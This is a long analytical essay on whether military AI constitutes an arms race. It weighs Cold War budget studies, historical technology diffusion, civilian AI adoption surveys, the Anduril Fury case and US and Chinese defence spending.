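Studies of the Cold War often found that a rival's military spending did little to explain a state's own. In *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy* (1975), Hans Rattinger found that bureaucratic momentum explained most of the defence budgets of European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, as ministries started from last year's figure and adjusted it. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) compared arms-race models with domestic ones for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and the arms-race models did poorly. Results for regional rivals are more mixed. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found a Richardson-type arms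 race between India and Pakistan but not between Greece and Turkey.

These tests could easily miss a real reaction. Western researchers had only rough estimates of Soviet spending. Last year's budget also reflects any earlier reaction to the rival, so the fact that it predicts this year's budget does not prove that habit alone drives spending. And a state can respond by changing what it buys without spending more, which a test on total budgets would not detect. MIRVs multiplied American warheads during a period when, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974, spending on strategic forces was lower than it had been around 1960.

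The statistics are evidence against the idea that rival states automatically match each other's spending. They are less informative about particular weapons, where the histories show that states clearly responded to each other, though domestic politics also played a large part.

### Civilian technologies

The best-documented case of slow civilian diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example. In 1900, almost 20 years after Edison's first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to BBC News' *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

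In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the change from this system to one in which each machine had its own motor. For years many owners chose an intermediate system, group drive, in which one motor turned a shaft for several machines. That let them keep their old plant, which still worked and was not worth scrapping. Individual motors made the overhead shafts unnecessary, so a new factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. A fault or alteration in one department no longer stopped the others.

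David and Wright find that for about three decades before the 1920s, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital. In the 1920s it grew over 5% a year faster, and 13 of 14 major industry groups improved. David and Wright attribute this only partly to electricity. Large regional utilities had made power cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had raised real wages by at least half, which gave owners a reason to reorganise.

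The dates of electrification are more certain than its effect on productivity. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that the destruction of census records left little evidence from individual factories, and some economists doubt that electrification raised productivity much across the industrial countries.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Arrival dates are often unrecorded, so the paper inferred them from the shape of later growth, which is steep soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. The average lag was 45 years. Lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 draft, and differences between technologies explained three times as much of the variation as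 differences between countries did.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years, with lags of 75 years for rail freight, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Across the sample, technologies invented a century later had lags about two-thirds shorter.

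That trend weakens the case that civilian AI must take as long to spread as electricity did. The recent figures probably exaggerate the acceleration, though, because data that end in 2023 cannot include a 40-year lag for a technology invented in 2009. An adoption lag also ends when a technology arrives, which may be long before most people use it well. The averages for electricity and the internet therefore leave out the slow factory rebuilding that David and Wright describe.

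### Electricity in armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that armed forces did not electrify much faster than factories. If they are right, rivalry does not make armed forces quick to adopt every useful technology. They expect a general-purpose technology to change an armed force through many separate uses and through the productivity of the factories that supply it, with the largest effects coming only after decades. Their test case is the military history of electricity, which they contrast with that of the submarine, a specialised weapon with few other uses.

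Their dates for individual innovations allow a rough comparison:

| Innovation | First in service | In wide use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 |
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio, German air force | 1916–18 | 1938 | about 20 |
| Electric gun firing, British navy | early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet | about 40 |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers disliked a device that let people on land give orders to captains at sea. Armed forces also needed electricians, whom civilian firms could hire away. By the end of the Second World War, the British corps that maintained electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members.

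Few people foresaw which military uses of electricity would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness.

Some armed forces gained much more from electricity than others. Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, whose army funded electrical research and trained its own specialists but lacked a strong domestic electrical industry. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Russians had so few telephones and trained signallers that the Germans could listen to their marching orders. The Russian navy did much better with submarines, which required a small group of experts rather than a whole industry. Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI will follow the same pattern as electricity. If AI took as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early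 2010s, its full military effect would not come until around the 2050s.

Ding and Dafoe's own dates weaken the argument. Radio took about as long to reach wide use in the British navy as submarines did in the leading navies. Electricity looks slow mainly because it had dozens of military uses that began at different times, so the process could take 70 years even if each use took 15. Wide use is also a loose standard, since for radio in the British navy it means a patchy global network. And the account rests on one historical case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. It gives good reason to doubt that AI will transform armed forces all at once, but it doesn't show that any particular use, such as drone guidance, must spread slowly.

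Electricity also played a part in the naval race. Electrical instruments and communications made a dreadnought's big guns effective at long range by letting one control position direct them together, and fleets of dreadnoughts relied on radio. Britain and Germany were anxiously counting battleships that contained a technology still spreading gradually through both navies.

### Adoption capacity

Horowitz developed the theory of adoption capacity to explain why some military innovations spread faster than others. In his account, the speed depends on how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. Cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has a commercial market. Organisational change is harder if the innovation alters what a military service sees as its main job or threatens its leaders. If few countries can meet both demands, the first to adopt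 keeps its advantage for a long time.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* uses the aircraft carrier as its main example. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but valued it mostly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships, on which its admirals had made their careers. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Their approach was hard to copy even after everyone could see that it worked, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

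AI could be much easier to copy than a ship. Software is easier to reproduce, and although training a model may need expensive hardware, running it takes far less computing power. Companies also have commercial reasons to spread AI. They sell across borders, imitate each other and sometimes publish their tools, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015. If armies want much the same programs as businesses, a first adopter's lead might be short. Horowitz also describes the opposite case, in which early adopters keep their lead because the most valuable uses come from secret military research or need more computing power than most countries can afford.

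Ding and Dafoe object that an army has not electrified just because it has bought one generator. They argue that the advantage goes to countries with many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to hundreds of tasks. Horowitz's theory is compatible with much of this, because he treats organisational change and cost as separate obstacles. In 2018 he expected that armed forces would easily adopt software for sorting drone footage, because it threatens nobody's status, but would find it hard to adopt swarms that displace piloted aircraft. AI could therefore reach many armed forces quickly and still leave large differences in how well they use it. Talk of "first-mover advantage" tends to obscure this distinction between having AI and using it well.

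### Railways

Railways spread over decades, mainly to serve merchants and passengers. By the middle of the nineteenth century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them, as Horowitz notes, and the others then reorganised to catch up. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies moved more than 400,000 men to the French frontier in under three weeks. No country could keep a lead in the railways themselves, because commerce was spreading track across the continent anyway.

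States then began to compete over particular lines. The historian David Stevenson called this a railway race in *War by Timetable?* (1999). German war plans before 1914 relied on beating France before Russia could bring up its army. In 1913 France agreed to let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year for railways, on condition that it built lines to speed its mobilisation in the west. This alarmed German generals, since each day Russia saved left them one day less for their campaign in France. They had little reason to worry about passenger traffic farther east.

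Earlier arms races were over things whose value to one state depended directly on what its rival had, and which the rival could see or at least estimate. Battleships and missiles fit this description, as do railway lines to a hostile frontier, though they were not weapons. Electricity, radio and the ordinary railway network were useful whatever the enemy did, so armed forces adopted them as they found uses, trained people and overcame objections. A technology's degree of specialisation probably affects how fast it spreads more than rivalry does. Submarines reached all the leading navies in 13 years, although navies competed ship for ship much less over submarines than over battleships.

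Military AI includes both weapons that states might race to build and general-purpose technologies. An interceptor drone's value depends on the drones it has to stop, so states could plausibly race to build better ones. Software for ordering spare parts saves the same amount of money whatever weapons the enemy has. Targeting software is closer to the electrical equipment in a dreadnought, a general technology that states may adopt faster because it improves a weapon they are already racing to build.

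## Surveys and statistics on civilian adoption

AI may spread faster than electricity, which took decades to change factories. Several large surveys, mostly in the United States, now track how many firms and workers use AI. Their figures for 2026 range from about one in six to nearly nine in ten, depending on what each survey counts.

### Firms and workers

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest results available in early December 2026, 25.0% said yes and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The survey rotates through 1.2 million businesses, and each fortnightly round in late 2025 drew about 20,000 responses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025, so it rose by roughly seven percentage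 points in eleven months.

AI use varies widely by industry and firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use in early May was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes publishing and software, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI.

The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to a survey of 23,068 employees described in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share using AI daily grew by more than half, while the share using it at least a few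 times a year grew by less than a fifth, which suggests that many people who had tried AI were coming to rely on it.

The consultancy McKinsey mostly surveys executives and senior managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on its survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Large businesses are overrepresented, since more than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

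In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives national figures from the EU's statistics agency, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The EU figure excludes the smallest firms, so it isn't directly comparable with the American one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports on a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. American firms reported the most use, and Mexican and South African firms the least. Firms in most of these countries expected their use of generative AI, which produces text or images, to fall over the next three years and their use of other kinds of AI to rise.

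### Why the measures give different speeds

Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms used AI, and another found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the third, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. All three could be right because they measure different things. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. A bank with 100,000 staff counts once in the first survey and 100,000 times in the third, even if most of its staff never use AI.

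The wording of survey questions also affects reported adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. When it began asking about any business function, the reported adoption rate in manufacturing more than doubled, to about 12%, though very little of that increase can have been real growth.

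The largest differences between surveys come from how much use they require before counting someone as a user. A person can qualify by trying a chatbot once. Daily use requires a habit, and reorganising work requires managers who are willing to change who does what. Productivity gains depend on all of these, and on whether the tasks that AI speeds up were bottlenecks.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls American use "widespread but shallow". The paper surveyed nearly 14,000 workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupations. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but usage did not exceed 70% for any task. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among firms. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66%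 use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace them. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

The survey used by Bick and colleagues also covers time spent using AI and time saved. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours, and it saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours, though the savings figure relies on people's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without it.

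| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | 18% (end of 2025) | 25% (late 2026) | Allen; Lichtenberg |
| US employees using AI at least a few times a year | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) | Kemp; Gallup |
| US employees using AI daily | 10% (August 2025) | 16% (August 2026) | Kemp; Gallup |
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (mid-2026) | FRED Blog |
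| US work hours that generative AI saves | 1.6% (2024) | 2.2% (mid-2026) | FRED Blog |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey reporting any effect on operating profit | about 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The flat profit figure is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks. It counts how many organisations see any effect on profit, so it would not change if the effect doubled at those organisations. Competition can also force firms to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices. Still, 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, and more of that gain would probably have shown up in their employers' accounts if firms had reorganised around AI.

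Firms have tended to underestimate how quickly they would adopt AI and overestimate how much it would reduce their workforces. The latest Census adoption figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

### Personal computers and the internet

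To compare AI with earlier technologies, researchers have to decide when each one started. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) dates each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and personal computers took about twelve.

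AI's lead over the PC in early adoption is much smaller at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release, while 25% had used computers three years after the IBM PC's. They suggest that AI spread faster outside work partly because of cost, since computers were expensive and ChatGPT has a free version. ChatGPT also takes no technical skill to use.

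ChatGPT also spread quickly partly because people already had the computers, phones and internet connections needed to use it, which had themselves taken decades to spread. Counting from 2022 makes AI adoption look faster too. Firms were using machine learning long before then, and counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s would make AI look slower than the internet. Fast early adoption does not guarantee that a technology will reach everyone quickly. Twenty years after their first mass-market products, the internet had reached 75% of people and personal computers 66%.

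### What slows adoption in health care

Health care uses less AI than finance or professional services, though Allen points out that the official categories exaggerate the gap. They put drug companies under manufacturing and life-science laboratories under professional services, and both are probably heavy users.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates much diagnostic software, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, as a medical device. The maker usually has to satisfy the agency before selling the software to hospitals. A substantial change may need another review, which is inconvenient for a technology that improves every few months.

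A doctor may face a malpractice claim for following a wrong recommendation from the software or for overruling a correct one. The safest course is to examine every scan anyway, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Bick and colleagues find low use of AI in work that involves direct contact with people or equipment, and suggest that responsibility and liability may be part of the reason where care or safety is at stake.

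The software also has to work with the hospital's image archive and patient records, and the hospital has to decide who acts on its warnings and how soon. A tool that performed well in the maker's tests may perform badly at a hospital with different patients or routines, as Epic's sepsis tool did. Local testing takes months, but Epic's failure suggests that this caution is reasonable.

Even very accurate software may not replace the specialist. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan, in slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, contrasts this with forecasts that radiology will grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that growth is forecast because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of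 tasks. Hinton's five years ended in 2021, though the growth forecasts could also be wrong.

These obstacles slow a hospital's office work less. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents from health-care providers and insurers said their organisation had used AI coding tools to build software that it would otherwise have bought. Only technology companies had a higher share, at 41%. The health-care figure comes from just 47 people, but it fits the idea that adoption depends more on how much harm an error could do than on the industry. For example, a hospital could adopt AI for scheduling within a year but take ten years to trust it with a diagnosis.

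### Is "decades" still plausible?

The strongest argument against a decades-long timetable is that more than a billion people already use AI, the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast, and AI agents can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had to rebuild them. A company may not have to rebuild anything to use an agent that can operate its existing software, much as a new employee would.

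Among McKinsey's respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share whose organisations were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year. In smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. About one in five respondents said that operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, a co-author of the survey, explains that the price per token (the small unit of text by which AI companies charge) has fallen, but the number of tokens customers use has risen even faster.

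Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models do not remove the main barriers, which are institutional. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm from the delay. Another of their examples supports the other side, however. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. The slow uptake had looked like people taking time to learn, but it was partly due to a badly designed menu. Better products can quickly remove barriers like that, but they cannot change who is liable for a missed tumour.

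The share of work hours that AI assists rose by about half in a little under two years. The existing figures fit either exponential or linear growth. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach half of all work hours in about eight years. If it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, that will take around 35 years.

First adoption by firms is easier to project. In the earlier Bass model example, adoption takes about 14 months to rise from 18% to 25%, slightly longer than it took among American businesses. On that curve, 90% of American businesses would be using AI in about ten years. An estimate of "decades" therefore looks too long for first use. It remains plausible but unproven for reorganised work, and it is hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large an effect would count as AI having arrived.

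### Building models and using them

The competition among AI companies to build better models is moving much faster than this. Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Lichtenberg, that companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. In the same research note, the bank estimates that construction connected with data centres has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the industry's general trend would imply. Companies have attributed 208,000 announced layoffs to AI since May 2023. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the layoff count omits jobs that firms left unfilled, but they suggest that building AI has so far affected employment at least as visibly as using it has.

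An AI laboratory that falls a year behind can lose its customers, while a retailer that waits a year to install a chatbot usually loses very little. The pace of model releases therefore should not be used as a measure of civilian adoption. An army's use of AI should be compared with a hospital's or a bank's, and all three use AI developed by the competing laboratories.

The race speeds up adoption somewhat by lowering prices and improving products. AI companies also need paying users to justify their spending, so they have begun to work on adoption directly. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, where they help farmers get personalised advice on pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that the companies are reluctantly accepting that a powerful model will not spread by itself.

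### Self-driving cars and careless competition

Companies in a race may also neglect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this has happened in many industries, including steamboats and meatpacking, because companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear that cost themselves. Their main evidence that AI is no exception is the self-driving car.

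Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded cautiously and published safety data, and it became the industry's leader. Uber had a lax safety culture. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit two years later. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded more aggressively than Waymo. California suspended its permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety helped decide which companies succeeded, and that regulators played a small but useful part because they could revoke licences.

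Three companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than safety. Waymo had a very rich parent company, while Uber was losing billions of dollars before it sold its self-driving unit. Tesla is harder to reconcile with the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as aggressive and note that critics accuse it of using customers as test drivers, yet it survived and launched its own robotaxi service in 2025. State regulation also left gaps. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had no testing permit, but Uber moved its testing to Arizona, where the fatal crash happened 15 months later.

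Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. Developers need experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but they can't put many on the road until they are fairly safe, so they have to expand in small steps. Narayanan's slides give self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example of adoption limiting the speed of innovation.

The checks on Uber and Cruise worked because the crashes happened on public streets, investigators could trace them to one company, and a state agency could take that company's cars off the road. Social media lacked these conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition there pushed safety aside while regulators were slow to act. These conditions are often missing in war too. Outsiders may never learn that software contributed to a strike on the wrong building, and no licensing agency can order an army to stop using the software.

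## Budgets, purchases and public displays of weapons

A rising defence budget does not by itself show that a state is reacting to a rival, because budgets also grow when prices rise or a new president wants a bigger army. A change of plan is better evidence. Britain's decision in 1909 to build eight battleships instead of four is a clear example, because historians can date it and count the extra ships. A similar case in military AI would be a purchase that exceeded a state's existing plans, came soon after a rival's move and made sense as a response to it. American budgets and contracts are public enough to look for such cases, but Chinese ones mostly are not.

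### The Beijing parade and the Fury

In September 2025 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched a military parade in Beijing that included several models of drone meant to fly beside fighter jets. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* (April 2026) cites three American defence and intelligence officials who said the Pentagon then concluded that its own programme for such aircraft was behind China's. Officials pressed American companies to do more. In March 2026 the Californian company Anduril began making a similar-looking aircraft, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official told the newspaper that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap.

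Most of the American half of this apparent six-month action-reaction loop was under way before the parade. The Fury is part of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an Air Force programme meant to provide uncrewed jets to accompany piloted ones. In April 2024, 17 months before the parade, the Air Force narrowed the programme's first round to designs from Anduril and General Atomics, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, a reference site. Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025 and planned to start production there in July 2026, according to Defense News' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). The Fury first flew at the end of October 2025, much too soon after the parade for the Chinese aircraft to have influenced its design.

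The parade therefore cannot explain why the United States has the Fury, which company builds it or where. At most, it explains why production in Ohio began in March instead of July, and there are other explanations. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, links the earlier start to military interest in uncrewed aircraft after battlefield results in Ukraine and elsewhere. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026) treats the earlier start as steady progress in an existing programme.

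Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* reports that Anduril was still competing with General Atomics when it opened the production line, and that the Air Force had not yet said how many aircraft it would buy. The winner could expect a contract for at least 100 aircraft, and Anduril's line could build up to 150 a year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of 'Fury' Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. A working factory presumably made Anduril's bid more attractive. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded Anduril a production contract.

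How early production began depends on which schedule you use. It started by 23 March, a little over three months before the original target. Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril's Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead* reports a later plan to begin in the second quarter of 2026, which would make the start as little as nine days early. FlightGlobal reports that Anduril had already been building the aircraft in small numbers in California. The first Fury made in Ohio left the line on 27 July.

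China may also have built its drones partly in response to the American programme, which was public long before the parade. Such displays are also so frequent that it is easy to find one that came shortly before an American decision. At the Zhuhai air show in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison. At the 2024 show, the state-owned manufacturer Norinco presented a brigade of vehicles and drones under AI control.

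Displays are also a poor guide to autonomy because they don't show how good a weapon's software is. Scharre told Rodriguez that rivals can count ships and aeroplanes but have no easy way to tell whose swarming algorithm is better. Announcements are no more reliable. In 2014 Russian planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. By 2018 Russia was testing an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria, where it lost its signal and missed targets. Governments that have to guess can overestimate a rival, as the United States did with Soviet missiles. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led early Pentagon work on AI, told The New York Times that states might field unsafe systems because each feels the other is hiding something.

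The Fury case is reasonable evidence that a display can add urgency to an existing programme. The evidence of a loop is one anonymous official's account of the motive. It would be much stronger if the Air Force had changed a contract after September 2025 to get its aircraft sooner.

### American requests for 2026 and 2027

The parade took place between two American budget requests, so we can compare spending plans from before and after it. The Pentagon set out its request for fiscal 2026 in July 2025. In April 2026 it set out its request for fiscal 2027, which began that October. Between the two requests, the Trump administration gave the Defense Department a second name, the Department of War.

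The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) requests $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $54.0 billion for them, about four times as much. It also requests $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The earlier document doesn't list AI separately under innovation spending, so it is unclear how much that category has grown. The two 2027 sums may overlap, but if they don't, they make up 7.8% of the whole request.

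| | 2026 request | 2027 request | 2027 request without the largest one-off sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $961.6bn | $1,450bn | $1,100bn |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4bn (1.4%) | $54.0bn (3.7%) | $14.8bn (1.3%) |
| AI and joint command networks | no separate figure | $58.5bn (4.0%) | at most $12.5bn (1.1%) |

For the whole budget, the last column leaves out all $350 billion that the Pentagon hopes to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass some spending with a simple majority in the Senate. That money includes $39.2 billion of the request for autonomous systems and $46.0 billion of the request for AI. Without it, the request for autonomous systems is only about 10% larger than the year before and a slightly smaller share of the budget. The comparison is rough because the 2026 request also included some reconciliation money.

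Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called the prospects for future reconciliation bills dim and suggested that 2027 could be a one-year surge. An arms race would require spending to keep growing as each side responded to the other. The Pentagon describes both sums as multi-year investments, so comparing them with one year's budget exaggerates their share of it.

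The biggest requested increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to the Replicator drone programme. It received $225.9 million in 2026, and the 2027 request is $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget.

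If the parade had caused the surge, much of the money should go to jets like the Fury. Those are in a separate $20.6 billion request with several other programmes, according to the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks the main $53.6 billion drone request down as follows:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | $16.9bn |
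| Defences against drones | $14.4bn |
| A supply network that can operate under attack | $13.5bn |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.5bn |
| Training, exercises and organisation | $4.3bn |

The document attributes the push to buy small drones, including ones that destroy themselves in an attack, to lessons from recent conflicts. At a briefing covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed specifically to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with other drones cheaply and on a large scale.

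The United States is adopting a tool it saw work in another country's war, which resembles diffusion more than an arms race. Spending on defences against drones looks more like an arms-race reaction, because it is meant to protect more than 250 sites from weapons that opponents already have. The Pentagon's language about AI is more openly competitive. Its overview book presents a plan for government-owned supercomputers as a way to "win the AI arms race".

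Part of the increase has a domestic cause. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and the Pentagon's request is 44% higher than its funding for 2026. Drone funding would still grow much faster than the rest of the budget, so the President's decision can't be the whole explanation.

### What Chinese tenders show

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for China, because its government does not publish a detailed military budget. The New York Times reports that some researchers think China's spending on military AI is comparable to America's, but it gives no figure. Researchers have therefore used the notices in which the Chinese military invites bids or announces the winners.

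CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has done much of this work. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about 1% of China's official defence budget. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote it, found that China was building systems that mirrored American ones. For example, it was trying to reproduce the Joint Fires Network, an American programme that would let a drone in one part of the world direct a strike from another.

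China's copying of the American network is more direct evidence than the parade that one country's programmes influence the other's. We still can't tell whether China copied the network because it felt threatened or because the idea looked useful. Armies copy allies as well as enemies, and firms copy competitors they don't fear. A device for jamming the American network would be clearer evidence of rivalry, because only a country that expected to face that network would have a use for it.

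The most secret programmes are unlikely to appear in public tenders, so the sample probably overrepresents routine purchases. A request for proposals records what a military wants, and the supplier may deliver it late or never. The 2026 study's documents end eight months before the parade, so they cannot show how China reacted to the latest American spending plans.

### Is the budget share too small for an arms race?

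Scharre argues against the term "arms race" using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It requires that two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%.

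In the 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions for an arms race but finds that military AI does not meet the spending condition. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 Scharre put the share at about 1%, again citing Bloomberg. Scharre told Rodriguez that this was "not even a priority", whatever defence leaders said, and that the real priority was the F-35 fighter.

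The 2027 request would reverse that ranking, with $58.5 billion for AI and command networks and $21.4 billion for the F-35. If Congress refuses the reconciliation money for AI, however, AI's share of the regular budget will be at most 1.1%, almost exactly what Scharre said.

Wallace's threshold for an arms race applies to total military spending, and the United States has crossed it. The Pentagon's funding rose from $861.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026, an increase of 17% before adjusting for inflation. The increase came entirely from reconciliation money, and AI accounts for little of it so far. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025, as it had in each of the two previous years. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below the threshold, although the official figure leaves out some military spending.

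A more basic objection to Scharre's argument is that software is cheap. Every F-35 is expensive to build, but once a company has written a guidance program, it costs very little to put it on another thousand drones. The Pentagon can also rent AI models for far less than private companies spent developing them. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, reports that the largest American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. That July, the Pentagon gave several AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

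If so, two states could respond to each other's software quickly and forcefully without much change in their budgets. MIRVs similarly multiplied American warheads while spending on strategic forces stayed below its earlier level. Scharre's 1% figure shows that military AI is not straining national budgets, which is one of the harms of a traditional arms race, but it is poor evidence that states are not reacting to each other.

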